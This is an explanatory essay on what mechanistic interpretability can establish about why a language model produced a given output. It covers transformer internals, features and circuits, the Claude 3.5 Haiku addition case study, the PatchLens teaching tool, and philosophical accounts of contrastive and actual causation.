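# What mechanistic interpretability can establish about the causes of a specific model output

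## What happens inside a language model when it produces an output?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the internal computation of neural networks. Most current work concerns language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model takes in text and computes what text is likely to follow. Researchers record the numbers a model computes on the way to an output, change some of them, and see how the output changes. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), an early paper from the AI company Anthropic, compares this work to trying to turn a compiled program back into readable source code.

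The more common way to judge a model is to give it inputs and grade its outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls this behavioural interpretability and reserves the word "mechanistic" for work that studies a model's internals and tests causal claims by intervening on them. The distinction matters in practice because two models can give identical answers on a test while one uses a sound method and the other uses a shortcut that fails elsewhere.

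### One prompt, from text to scores

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017, and they produce an output through the same steps. This section illustrates those steps with the prompt "The capital of France is".

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Suppose it makes five tokens here, one per word. The model holds a table with one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary, and it looks up the five rows it needs. Such a row is the token's embedding. In Gaperon, the 32-layer model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines, the internal vector at each token position is 4,096 numbers long. (Word order enters too, by a route that varies between designs.)

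The five vectors then pass through the layers, each of which contains an attention block followed by a block called an MLP, short for multi-layer perceptron. Each block takes in the current vectors, computes something from them, and adds its result back. If h stands for the vectors as they enter a layer, the layer does this:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Elhage and colleagues named this running sum the residual stream, and researchers say that blocks "read from" and "write to" it. The final vector is the original embedding plus everything the blocks added, so a later block can erase an earlier contribution only by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this.

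An attention block consists of many attention heads that move information between token positions in parallel. At each position, a head computes a "query" vector and compares it with "key" vectors at that position and all earlier ones to produce a set of weights that add up to one. The head then uses these weights to average the "value" vectors from those positions, and adds a transformed version of the average to the residual stream at the current position. A head at "is" might put most of its weight on "France" and copy over information about the country. A head computes where to copy from separately from what to copy, so a researcher can change one without changing the other.

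The MLP block processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to get a list of numbers, typically four times as long, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each, such as setting negative values to zero. The results are the activations of the block's neurons. A second matrix turns them back into a vector of the original length. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each neuron as having input weights that detect a pattern and output weights that form a fixed vector, which the neuron adds to the stream in proportion to its activation. Experiments have linked MLP blocks to the recall of facts, such as the capital of France, though the division of labour between attention heads and MLPs is rough.

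After the last layer, the model uses only the last of the five vectors to predict the next token. Each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so the last position is the only one with access to the whole prompt. The model multiplies its vector by an "unembedding" matrix to get one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

Since the final vector is a sum, and multiplying by a matrix preserves sums, the logit of "Paris" splits into one contribution from each head, one from each MLP block and one from the embedding. The embedding's contribution is easy to interpret because the direct path from embedding to unembedding can only reflect which word tends to follow which, as "Obama" follows "Barack". However, transformers rescale the vector before each block and again before the unembedding, so the split is exact only if one holds the last scaling factor at its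 value for this input. The split also measures only each component's direct contribution to the logit. A head that supplied "France" to a later MLP block, which then produced "Paris", may get almost no credit.

Large recent models depart from this textbook design. DeepSeek V4, an open model that the Chinese company DeepSeek (2026) released in April, is a "mixture of experts", which routes each token through a few MLP blocks chosen from many. According to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek V4* documentation, it also mixes several residual streams where the standard design has one. The overall path from tokens to logits stays the same, but tracking what each component adds is harder than it is with a single running sum.

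### From scores to a word

A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens or more, but this example uses three for simplicity, with the logits below. A function called softmax turns logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all three, here 175.9.

| Candidate token | Logit | e to that power | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
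| Paris | 5.0 | 148.4 | 84.4% |
| Rome | 3.0 | 20.1 | 11.4% |
| the | 2.0 | 7.4 | 4.2% |

The network's computation ends with a list of probabilities, from which the software then picks a token. *Failure by Interference* (2025) notes that systems typically either take the most probable token or sample, which means drawing a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. To sample, the software generates a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.844 gives "Paris", one between 0.844 and 0.958 gives "Rome", and anything higher gives "the". A draw of 0.31 gives "Paris". A draw of 0.90 would have given "Rome" with every number inside the network unchanged, so the draw is one of the causes of the output.

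The software then appends "Paris" to the prompt and runs the model again on six tokens to get the seventh. An answer of several hundred words takes at least several hundred such passes.

In the table, the logit for "Paris" is 2.0 higher than the logit for "Rome", which makes "Paris" e squared, or about 7.4, times as likely. The third token doesn't affect this ratio, and neither does anything that raises both logits equally. For example, a head that adds 1.5 to both, perhaps because it promotes city names in general, doesn't favour either. Instead of a raw probability, researchers therefore often measure the logit difference, which is the logit of the token the model produced minus the logit of a chosen alternative.

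### Weights, activations and features

A language model's computation involves two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. The weights are the entries of all the model's matrices. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every prompt. The activations are the numbers the model computes from a particular prompt, including the residual stream, attention patterns and neuron values. In the notes *Mech Interp, Variables, Interpretable Bases*, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah compares the weights to a program's compiled code and the activations to its memory while it runs. A question about one output is therefore mostly about the activations, with the weights as the rules for computing them.

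Reading this memory neuron by neuron mostly fails because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, give the example of a neuron that responds to pictures of cats and to pictures of cars. One neuron in a small language model responds to Korean text, academic citations, web requests and lines of English dialogue. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to label the roughly 307,000 neurons of the language model GPT-2 automatically. GPT-4 wrote short descriptions of the neurons, but only 5,203 neurons, under 2 percent, got one that accounted for more than half of the variation in their activity. Poor descriptions may explain some of the failures, but a neuron that did one nameable thing should have been easy to describe.

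The leading explanation for why training produces such neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has numbers to store them in. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) developed this idea on very small networks. For example, a single number might have to record both whether a text is in French and whether it is computer code. The network can use +1 for French and −1 for code. If only one is present, the sign shows which, and a function that zeroes negative values can recover either one cleanly. If both are present, they cancel and the information is lost. The scheme works well when the concepts are rare enough that they seldom occur together.

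The small networks learned this arrangement during training. When concepts appeared often in the artificial data, a network represented only the most important ones, each in its own direction at right angles to the others. As the concepts became rarer, it represented more of them, first in opposed pairs like the one above and then in more elaborate geometric patterns. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more concepts, because the number of directions almost at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. But directions that aren't exactly at right angles interfere, so when one concept is active, others look slightly active too.

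Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues cite work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though the network had enough neurons to give every concept its own, so the existence of such neurons does not prove superposition. Despite this uncertainty, researchers now look for features rather than studying individual neurons. Features are usually directions in the space of activations that correspond to a recognisable concept, and they may span many neurons. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* reported a method that broke down a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text.

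The word "feature" has no settled definition, and finding a feature is weaker evidence than it may sound. If pushing a model's activations along a direction changes whether the model refuses a request, that direction is clearly connected with refusal. But Barez and colleagues caution that the model may also represent refusal elsewhere or in other ways.

Features describe what a model has computed at some point, and researchers use circuits to describe how it got from one point to the next. A circuit is a subset of the model's components or features, together with the connections between them, that carries out a recognisable computation. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) introduced the idea and argued that meaningful algorithms could be found in the connections between neurons. In one well-known circuit in language models, two attention heads in different layers together find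 an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the score of the token that came after it. This lets the model continue a pattern it has seen once in the prompt.

### Full access to the numbers

Neuroscientists also want to know how a network of simple units produces behaviour, but they work under much harder conditions. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* describes one of their largest data sets, which combines recordings of about 75,000 neurons in one mouse with a map of half a billion synapses. Olah's essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists the advantages of studying artificial networks instead. Researchers can record every neuron without noise, on as many inputs as they like. They know which neurons are connected and how strongly. Another laboratory can examine the same neuron years later, because the network does not age or die.

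The greatest advantage in explaining a single output is that a researcher can rerun the model with one thing changed. Suppose the researcher sets the contribution of one attention head to zero at the last position of the France prompt and lets the rest of the model recompute. The logit of "Paris" falls from 5.0 to 3.5, and the other two logits do not change. The probability of "Paris" drops from 84.4 to 54.7 percent, and its logit lead over "Rome" shrinks from 2.0 to 0.5. Such a deliberate change is called an intervention, and its effect on this prompt is known exactly, up to the computer's rounding. Unlike in brain research, there is no need to estimate the effect statistically or by comparison with a similar subject. Intervening does require access to the model's weights, which people outside the company often lack.

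The same experiment does not show what information the head had copied or what later layers did with it. Recording more numbers would not automatically help. For these five tokens, reading the residual stream of a model of Gaperon's size once after each of its 32 layers already gives 655,360 numbers, and a complete list of them would be accurate but unusable.

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argued in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that researchers had every weight and operation of networks that recognise images or play Go, and could run any experiment on them, yet still could not explain how such a network distinguishes a cat from a dog. They suggested that understanding requires a compact description, and that some skills may not have one. Three rules are enough for unbeatable play at tic-tac-toe, but nobody has found a short list for Go, despite centuries of instructional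 books. They allowed that better descriptions of trained networks might still be found. Their pessimism also concerned whole networks, and an explanation of one token on one prompt has less to cover.

Even exact interventions can mislead. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a chip that engineers understand completely, the processor of an early video game console. In a faithful simulation, they removed transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some transistors stopped only one game. Labelling these "Donkey Kong transistors" would be wrong, even though the causal finding was correct, because they perform elementary operations, such as steps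 in addition, that one game happened to need and another did not. Jonas and Kording attributed part of the problem to the behaviour they tested, since starting a game uses many operations at once. They thought the removals would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single mathematical operation at every step.

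## How does explaining one output differ from describing the architecture or teaching how models work?

Someone who asks why a language model answered "Paris" might hear that the model predicts the next token, that a certain attention head copied information about France to the end of the prompt, or that the model works like autocomplete on a phone. Each can be a good answer, but to a different question, and evidence for one may not support another.

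"It predicts the next token" is an architecture description, which covers how a model works by design and holds for every output. A claim that an attention head contributed to a particular output is a causal explanation. It identifies factors that made the model produce that output rather than a named alternative, and it must correctly predict what changes when a researcher alters those factors and reruns the model. A comparison with autocomplete is a pedagogical account, a simplified story that succeeds if it helps a learner understand, even if it leaves out or changes details.

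Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". A description of its architecture can't explain that answer, because the description would be just as true if the model had answered "Rome". It can rule out some explanations. Each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so we can reject, without running an experiment, any explanation in which the model's computation at "France" depends on the word "is". But the architecture doesn't determine most of the model's behaviour. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish the architecture that programmers specify before training from the structure that emerges during it. For example, programmers decide how many attention heads a model has, but training determines what the heads do. A causal explanation of one output requires facts about this learned structure and evidence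 of which parts of it mattered on this prompt.

### Why this answer rather than that one?

Many why-questions contain a comparison, stated or not. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton gives the example of a famine in India. A drought may explain why the famine came this year rather than in other years, while the government's failure to stock food may explain why it struck India rather than other countries. Both are causes of the famine, and which one explains it depends on the alternative the questioner has in mind.

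Lipton proposes that a contrastive explanation cites a cause that made the difference. In the simplest cases, this is a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the case where it didn't happen. If Smith developed paresis, a complication of syphilis, and Jones did not, Smith's syphilis explains the difference only if Jones never had syphilis. If both had it, syphilis is still a cause of Smith's paresis, but it does not explain why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis.

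The same is true of logits. In the France example, a head that adds 1.5 to both cities' logits doesn't help explain why the model favoured "Paris" over "Rome". But it does help explain why the model favoured "Paris" over "the", because without the head that lead would shrink from 3.0 to 1.5. A question about how much the head mattered to the answer therefore needs to name an alternative.

Philosophers disagree about how much scientific explanation is contrastive. Shan's *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation* describes three views: that all of it is, that none of it genuinely is, and that the dispute is only about language. Interpretability researchers don't have to settle this, because their usual experimental measure, the logit difference, already compares one possible output token with another.

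Lipton also observed that comparing Smith with Jones is a substitute for the comparison people would like to make, between Smith as he is and the same Smith without the disease. Nobody can do that with a person, but rerunning a language model on the same prompt with one activation changed comes close. The difference is that the researcher starts by changing a suspected cause, whereas Lipton starts from a different outcome and asks what would have been different earlier. Several different changes might each have turned "Paris" into "Rome".

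### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024. Given the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the model correctly answered 95. The paper traces this answer with an attribution graph, a map of how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. The graph shows two parallel paths.

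One path estimates the answer. Features for adding something near 57 feed into a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates features for a sum near 92. The other path works out the last digit. Features for a number ending in 9 feed into one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which activates features for a sum ending in 5. Lindsey and colleagues call the middle step in each path a lookup table, because the model seems to have memorised the sums of single digits, as many people do. Neither path is enough alone, but together they give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

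The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens to get 9. This is the method that schools teach, and the graph shows no sign of it. The obvious objection is that the model might have used a different method in the conversation than on the bare sum. Lindsey and colleagues checked by tracing the 95 in the conversation too, and found the same features at work. Their explanation for the mismatch is that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to do arithmetic separately, through whatever internal steps training happened to produce. (How far such self-reports deserve trust in general is a separate matter.)

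Several true and false things that one might say about this answer belong to different accounts:

| Statement | Kind of account | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| The model computed a score for every token in its vocabulary, and 95 came out on top. | Architecture description, plus a report of the result | The model runs in some other way |
| Features for "6 plus 9" made the last digit a 5 rather than an 8. | Causal explanation | Changing those features leaves the last digit alone |
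| Features for "near 92" made the answer 95 rather than 45. | Causal explanation | Changing those features leaves the size of the answer alone |
| The model carried the one. | Causal claim about this output | The model's internal steps contain no carrying |
| To add 36 and 59, carry the one. | Pedagogical account of addition | Pupils who learn it still can't add |

The last two rows use nearly the same words. The explanation about carrying the one is an excellent arithmetic lesson, and it is wrong only as a report of what this model did.

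Anthropic's researchers tested predictions that follow from the causal rows. They set the features for a number ending in 6 to the negative of their normal values. This suppressed the features for a sum ending in 5 but left the features for a sum near 92 mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98. The result fits two largely separate paths better than it fits the school method, because in the school method the tens digit depends on a carry from the ones and no step estimates the whole sum independently.

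The results are consistent with separate paths, but they contradict the idea that the model doubles the remaining digit when one is suppressed. Doubling could explain why the model answered 98 without the 6, since 9 plus 9 ends in 8. But it also predicts that suppressing the 9 should give 92, because 6 plus 6 ends in 2, and the model answered 91.

A cleaner test used a very different prompt, in which the model predicts the year in a citation of the journal *Polymer*. The features for "6 plus 9" are active here too. The volume number is 36, and the year before the journal's founding was 1959, so the right year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced these features with the ones for "9 plus 9", the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The explanation predicts the final 8, because 9 plus 9 is 18. The experiment did not explain how the model recognised that a journal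 citation called for addition.

### How one account turns into another

General findings about models are easy to mistake for explanations of single answers. For example, induction heads are the attention heads behind the pattern-continuing circuit from the previous section. Given "ABABA", a model with induction heads can look up what followed "A" earlier and predict "B". *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) points out that these heads are only one part of the causal path. A full explanation would also cover how the model recognises a repeating two-token pattern, and how attending to the earlier "B" leads it to predict another.

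Another problem is that, on ordinary text, several mechanisms can favour the same word. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is Paris. The capital of France is" and the model answers "Paris". Induction heads could have copied the word from the first sentence, but the model could also have recalled the fact, as it does when the first sentence is missing. We can't tell which happened just from knowing that models have induction heads. Changing the first "Paris" to "Rome" would be more informative. If the model still answers "Paris", copying was at least not strong enough to determine the answer on the changed prompt.

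Lindsey and colleagues give a case in which an active mechanism pushes towards a wrong answer. On the code fragment "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the features for "4 + 5" promote the answer 9, which would be correct if the sum were the whole problem. They also feed later features that use 9 as an intermediate step, and the model answers 27. Someone who knew only that addition features were active would misunderstand what they were doing.

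Kästner and Crook argue that society needs general knowledge of how models work more than it needs explanations of single outputs, and they use the image model CLIP to show why. CLIP classifies an apple as a phone if someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on it. Highlighting the label shows which part of the picture mattered, but not why the model relied on the writing instead of the fruit. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name, which let them predict the same mistake for other objects. The argument is persuasive if the goal is to predict when a model will fail, but knowing that a mechanism exists doesn't establish that it produced a particular answer.

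Diagrams cause a different confusion, because a reader who sees only a handful of boxes and arrows can easily think they show the whole computation. The two-path account of 36 plus 59 is already a simplification, since the more detailed diagram by Lindsey and colleagues has a third path of intermediate precision. To draw such diagrams, they remove the weaker connections and group related features by hand, and they describe the results as "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications". They also report that their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successes capture a small fraction of what the model does.

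### Teaching with real interventions

Educational material on language models mostly teaches the architecture, but *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser tool that lets people with no research background intervene on a large model. The tool displays a prompt as a grid, with a row for each token and a column for each layer. Each cell shows the word closest to the model's internal state at that token and layer. The tool finds these words with the logit lens, a technique that applies the model's final unembedding step early.

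In the main example, a learner enters two matching unfinished sentences, one about which city the Eiffel Tower is in and one about the Colosseum. The learner then drags one cell from the first sentence's grid onto the second's. This performs activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another. A single patch at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, changes the answer to the Colosseum prompt from "Rome" to "Paris".

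The simplifications are deliberate. PatchLens patches one layer and one position in one pair of prompts, whereas researchers normally test many of each. A successful patch therefore shows that this activation was enough to change this answer, but not that the model holds the information nowhere else or that the same place matters for another pair of prompts. The logit lens is also imprecise. It can miss information that the model uses later, and a word that ranks first at one layer may no longer rank highly a few layers later. More faithful versions exist, but they have to be fitted separately to each model.

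Lincroft and colleagues compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer, a popular interactive guide to the architecture, in a study of 61 non-experts. The 32 PatchLens users answered an average of 7.4 of 13 knowledge questions correctly, compared with 8.7 for the 29 Transformer Explainer users. The difference was too uncertain to show that either tool taught more, but the results rule out a sizeable advantage for PatchLens. PatchLens users explored more, with 21 of them writing at least one prompt from scratch, compared with one person in the other group. They also found the work slightly less demanding, giving it a median rating of 7 out of 10, compared with 8 in the other group.

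PatchLens users answered 57 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 67 percent in the other group, but they rated their own understanding about as highly (3.5 out of 5, compared with 3.3). Their self-ratings exceeded their scores on six of the nine topics, compared with one topic in the other group. These comparisons are only descriptive, but the pattern is worrying because PatchLens results are so easy to over-interpret.

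The study provides less evidence about whether people learned to explain outputs. Its questions covered topics such as how models generate text and what the context window contains, and none of the nine learning objectives was to explain why a model gave a particular answer. The closest measure was a self-rating. Before and after the session, participants rated whether they could explain why a model produced one response "rather than a different one". More people raised their rating after using PatchLens than after using Transformer Explainer, but the difference was too small to distinguish the groups. A higher rating also shows only confidence, which the rest of the study gives some reason to distrust.

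### What makes an explanation mechanistic?

In philosophy of science, a mechanism is a set of parts whose organised causal interactions produce an effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* distinguishes knowing a mechanism from knowing only that a cause has an effect. For example, a randomised trial can show that a drug leads to recovery without showing how. By this standard, finding that suppressing one feature changes an answer identifies a cause but not a mechanism. The two paths in the addition example come closer to describing a mechanism because they include intermediate steps.

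Interpretability researchers use "mechanistic" much more loosely. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four meanings. The strictest in common use is research that uncovers causal mechanisms inside a network. A broader one is any study of a model's internals, whether or not it tests causes. The third is work from a particular community, which grew up largely around Chris Olah's research and AI safety. The fourth is all interpretability research. Olah introduced the term to distinguish the study of circuits from methods that highlight the important pixels of an image. Some researchers now want to reserve it for explanations that follow the entire path from input to output, which would exclude most of the early work, including that on induction heads. The label is therefore weak evidence that a paper contains a causal explanation.

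*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) proposes a stricter definition, which requires explanations to be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A "model-level" explanation concerns the neural network, not the larger software system around it. It can explain the 84.4 percent probability of "Paris" in the France example, but not why that word was the output if the software drew it at random.

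An ontic explanation refers to things that really exist in the model, while an epistemic explanation may use convenient fictions to help people understand or predict. Saying that Claude 3.5 Haiku "carries the one" when it adds is such a fiction. The features in the attribution graph are harder to classify, because they belong to a more readable model that stands in for parts of the original. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat their graphs as hypotheses and test them by intervening on the original model.

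To meet the causal-mechanistic requirement, an explanation must trace every step from cause to effect without unexplained gaps. It must also be falsifiable, meaning that some result could prove it wrong. The digit swap in the *Polymer* citation is the right kind of test for falsifiability. But the explanation meets the causal-mechanistic requirement only in part, because its first step, how the model recognises that it should add, is unexplained.

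Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish an explanation that reproduces a model's outputs from one that matches its internal steps. They call the first property behavioural faithfulness and the second explanatory faithfulness, which other researchers call mechanistic faithfulness. For example, a program that adds by carrying gives the same answers as the model on every sum the model gets right, so it is behaviourally faithful on those sums. But the model doesn't add by carrying, and no number of correct answers could show this.

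One definition of faithfulness applies to a whole set of inputs, because its main purpose is to help explain how models generalise. An explanation of one output only has to be right about that output. For example, an explanation of how a model adds 36 and 59 can be correct even if the model adds 47 and 12 differently.

### What an explanation can leave out

A complete account of even one output would be far too long for anyone to use, so every usable explanation omits something. Philosophers have argued for years over whether such omissions are a defect. The standard example is the Hodgkin–Huxley model of how nerve cells fire, which included the opening and closing of channels in the cell membrane but did not specify the molecules responsible. The philosopher Carl Craver called it a mechanism sketch, not a full mechanistic explanation. Critics replied that leaving out detail can sometimes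 improve an explanation. The two sides may be closer than they appear. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver denies believing that more detail is always better and accepts that scientists leave details out for good practical reasons.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Michael Strevens holds that an explanation of an event should keep only the causal influences that made a difference to whether the event happened. The exact shape of a rock may affect how a window shatters, but an explanation of why the window broke at all can usually leave the shape out. The shape has to be included when explaining why the window broke into these particular pieces.

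For language models, this suggests asking whether an omission changes the predictions that matter for the question. In the addition example, a diagram that leaves out the third path can still explain why the answer ended in 5 rather than 8. But it could mislead someone who wants to know what happens when the roughest estimate is removed, because the third path, which has intermediate precision, might keep the answer close to 95 anyway.

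The choice of parts also depends on the question. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) rejects the idea that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without treating any one level as the only real one, and the paper says interpretability researchers should likewise judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a trained model does have a unique ideal explanation, but they agree that an explanation people can use is always relative to a chosen level of precision. Someone who needs a guarantee about a safety-critical system needs more detail than someone who only wants to steer a model roughly.

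This defence applies to simplifications that give the right predictions within a stated range, not to the claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku carried the one. A pupil can safely learn to add from that claim, but an engineer trying to fix the model's addition mistakes would look for a carrying step that the researchers' graph gives no reason to expect.

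## When is something inside a model a cause of one particular output?

Testing a causal explanation of an output requires a standard for what counts as a cause. Most interpretability researchers rely on interventionism, the view of causation that the philosopher James Woodward and the computer scientist Judea Pearl did much to develop. On this view, X is a cause of Y if changing X from outside would change Y, provided that the change affects Y only through X.

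Pearl's notation for such a change is the do-operator. Writing do(X = x) means that someone has set X to x, while X = x alone means only that X has that value. Suppose a neuron is active on 100 of 1,000 prompts, exactly the ones that mention France. The model answers "Paris" on 90 of those 100 prompts and on none of the others. Suppose also that no later component uses the neuron. If a researcher forces it to be active on all 1,000 prompts, the model still answers "Paris" on the same 90:

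P(Paris | neuron active) = 90/100 = 0.90

P(Paris | do(neuron active)) = 90/1,000 = 0.09

The neuron predicts the answer without causing it, because both depend on the word "France".

### Single events and general tendencies

"Smoking causes lung cancer" is a claim about a general tendency. "David's thirty years of heavy smoking caused his cancer last year" is a claim about one event, and it could be false even though the general claim is true. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, calls the cause of a single event an actual cause.

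The same distinction applies to neural networks. *What caused what?* (Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat human champions at Go. It distinguishes the general question of whether a certain formation typically leads AlphaGo to invade from the question of actual causes, which is which part of the board led it to choose one particular move. In a language model, an attention head might raise the score of the correct capital city on average over a thousand prompts but have no effect on the prompt in question.

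To find an actual cause, a researcher has to change the suspected cause and keep the event's outside circumstances the same. For a language model, those circumstances are the prompt and, if the software samples its tokens, the random number it drew. In the France example, zeroing one head's contribution lowered the probability of "Paris" from 84.4 to 54.7 percent. If the draw was 0.31, the software picks "Paris" with or without the head. If the draw was 0.60, it picks "Paris" with the head and "Rome" without it. The head has the same effect on the probabilities in both cases, but it changes the word only in the second. Without a record of the draw, a researcher can explain the probability of a sampled word but can't say whether the head changed which word was picked.

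### Causes have alternatives too

The previous section explained that an output needs a named alternative, as in "Paris" rather than "Rome". The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer argues that causes need one too. *Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models* (2023) illustrates his view with a broken window. Throwing a rock rather than a pebble caused the window to shatter rather than crack, and throwing the rock rather than nothing caused it to shatter rather than stay intact.

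Suppose the software always takes the top-scoring token. With the head zeroed, "Paris" still leads "Rome" by 3.5 to 3.0, so the answer doesn't change. Now suppose the researcher gives the head the value it has on "The capital of Italy is", and this adds 1.5 to "Rome" instead of "Paris". "Rome" then wins by 4.5 to 3.5. So the head carrying information about France rather than Italy was a cause of the answer, but the head carrying that information rather than none was not. Both findings are correct, and reporting only that the head "mattered" or "didn't matter" would leave out the difference. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) defines a contrastive cause as a pair, made up of an event that caused what happened and a corresponding event that would have caused the alternative.

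### The but-for test and its repair

Lawyers often use the but-for test, under which C caused E if E would not have happened without C. Removing a component and rerunning the model is a but-for test. The test fails when something else would have produced the same result. In a standard example, Suzy throws a rock that smashes a bottle a moment before Billy's rock would have hit it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have smashed the bottle anyway, yet most people would say Suzy's throw broke it.

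Halpern and Pearl proposed a definition of actual cause that handles such cases, and Halpern simplified it in 2015. It uses a model M, which is a set of equations for how variables depend on one another, and a context u, which covers everything determined outside those equations. For a language model, M can be the network's own computation, and u the prompt and any random draw. The variable or group of variables X, with actual value x, is an actual cause of an outcome φ if it meets three conditions:

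- **AC1:** (M, u) ⊨ X = x and φ. Both the cause and the outcome actually happened.
- **AC2:** There is a set of other variables W, with actual values w, and a different value x′ for X, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. In words, changing X while holding W at the values it actually had would have prevented the outcome.
- **AC3:** X is minimal. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

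The symbol ⊨ means that the statement after it is true in that model and context, the arrows stand for interventions, and ¬ means "not". If W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test. AC3 excludes irrelevant additions, such as the sneeze in "dropping a cigarette and sneezing caused the fire".

Two small cases show what the definition adds. Components A and B can each contribute either 0 or 3 to the lead of "Paris" over "Rome", and the model answers "Paris" if that lead is above zero.

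In the first case, components A and B both write 3, but a later step caps their total at 3. This is overdetermination, where either cause alone would have been enough. In the second case, A writes 3 and B is a backup that writes 3 only if A is absent. Philosophers call this preemption.

| Intervention | Lead with overdetermination: min(A + B, 3) − 1 | Lead with a backup: A + B − 1 |
|---|---|---|
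| None | min(3 + 3, 3) − 1 = 2 | 3 + 0 − 1 = 2 |
| Remove A | min(0 + 3, 3) − 1 = 2 | 0 + 3 − 1 = 2 |
| Remove A and hold B at its actual value | min(0 + 3, 3) − 1 = 2 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Remove both | min(0 + 0, 3) − 1 = −1 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |

Removing A changes nothing in either case, so a researcher who stopped there would wrongly conclude that A is irrelevant in both.

With overdetermination, A and B are each enough to produce the answer, so removing A alone doesn't change it, whichever other components are held at their actual values. The same goes for B. Removing both changes the answer to "Rome", so the pair is the cause and each component is part of it. Halpern gives the example of a forest that burns after lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, when either would have been enough. Earlier versions of the definition count the lightning and the match as separate causes, because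 they let a researcher test the lightning while supposing that the match never fell. The 2015 version lets a researcher hold other variables only at their actual values.

When B is a backup, A is a cause by itself. B actually wrote 0, and if we keep it at 0 while removing A, the lead falls to −1. B is not a cause of "Paris", since it wrote nothing and making it write 3 would only raise the lead to 5. The same reasoning applies to the bottle. Billy's rock never hit it, and if we hold that fact fixed, the bottle breaks only if Suzy throws.

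### What the verdict depends on

The toy components can write only 0 or 3, but real activations can take a wide range of values. If A could write −3 in the overdetermined case, the lead would be min(−3 + 3, 3) − 1 = −1, and A alone would be a cause. AC2 requires only that some alternative value would change the outcome, so if any number is allowed, very many components in a real network will qualify as causes. A useful claim must therefore specify the replacement value, such as zero, an average, or the value from a particular other prompt.

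Whether something counts as a cause also depends on the choice of variables. Halpern adds variables to the forest example that record whether the fire started from lightning only, from the match only, or from both. If the first two are held at "no" and the lightning is removed, there is no fire, so the lightning becomes a cause in its own right. Likewise, an analysis of attention heads and an analysis of features can differ on what caused the same output.

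A harder problem is that holding one factor fixed can make another look important even when its effects cancel out. In one of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. The victim would also have survived if the bodyguard had done nothing. But with the poison held fixed, the victim dies without the antidote, so the antidote counts as a cause of survival.

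The same thing could happen in a network. Suppose other components give "Paris" a lead of 2, A adds 3, and B responds to A by subtracting 3. The lead is 2 + 3 − 3 = 2. Removing A also stops B, so the lead stays at 2. Removing A while holding B at −3 lowers the lead to −1. These are the same results as in the backup case, although here A made no net difference. Removing only B distinguishes the two cases, because the lead stays at 2 if B is an idle backup but rises to 5 if B was cancelling A.

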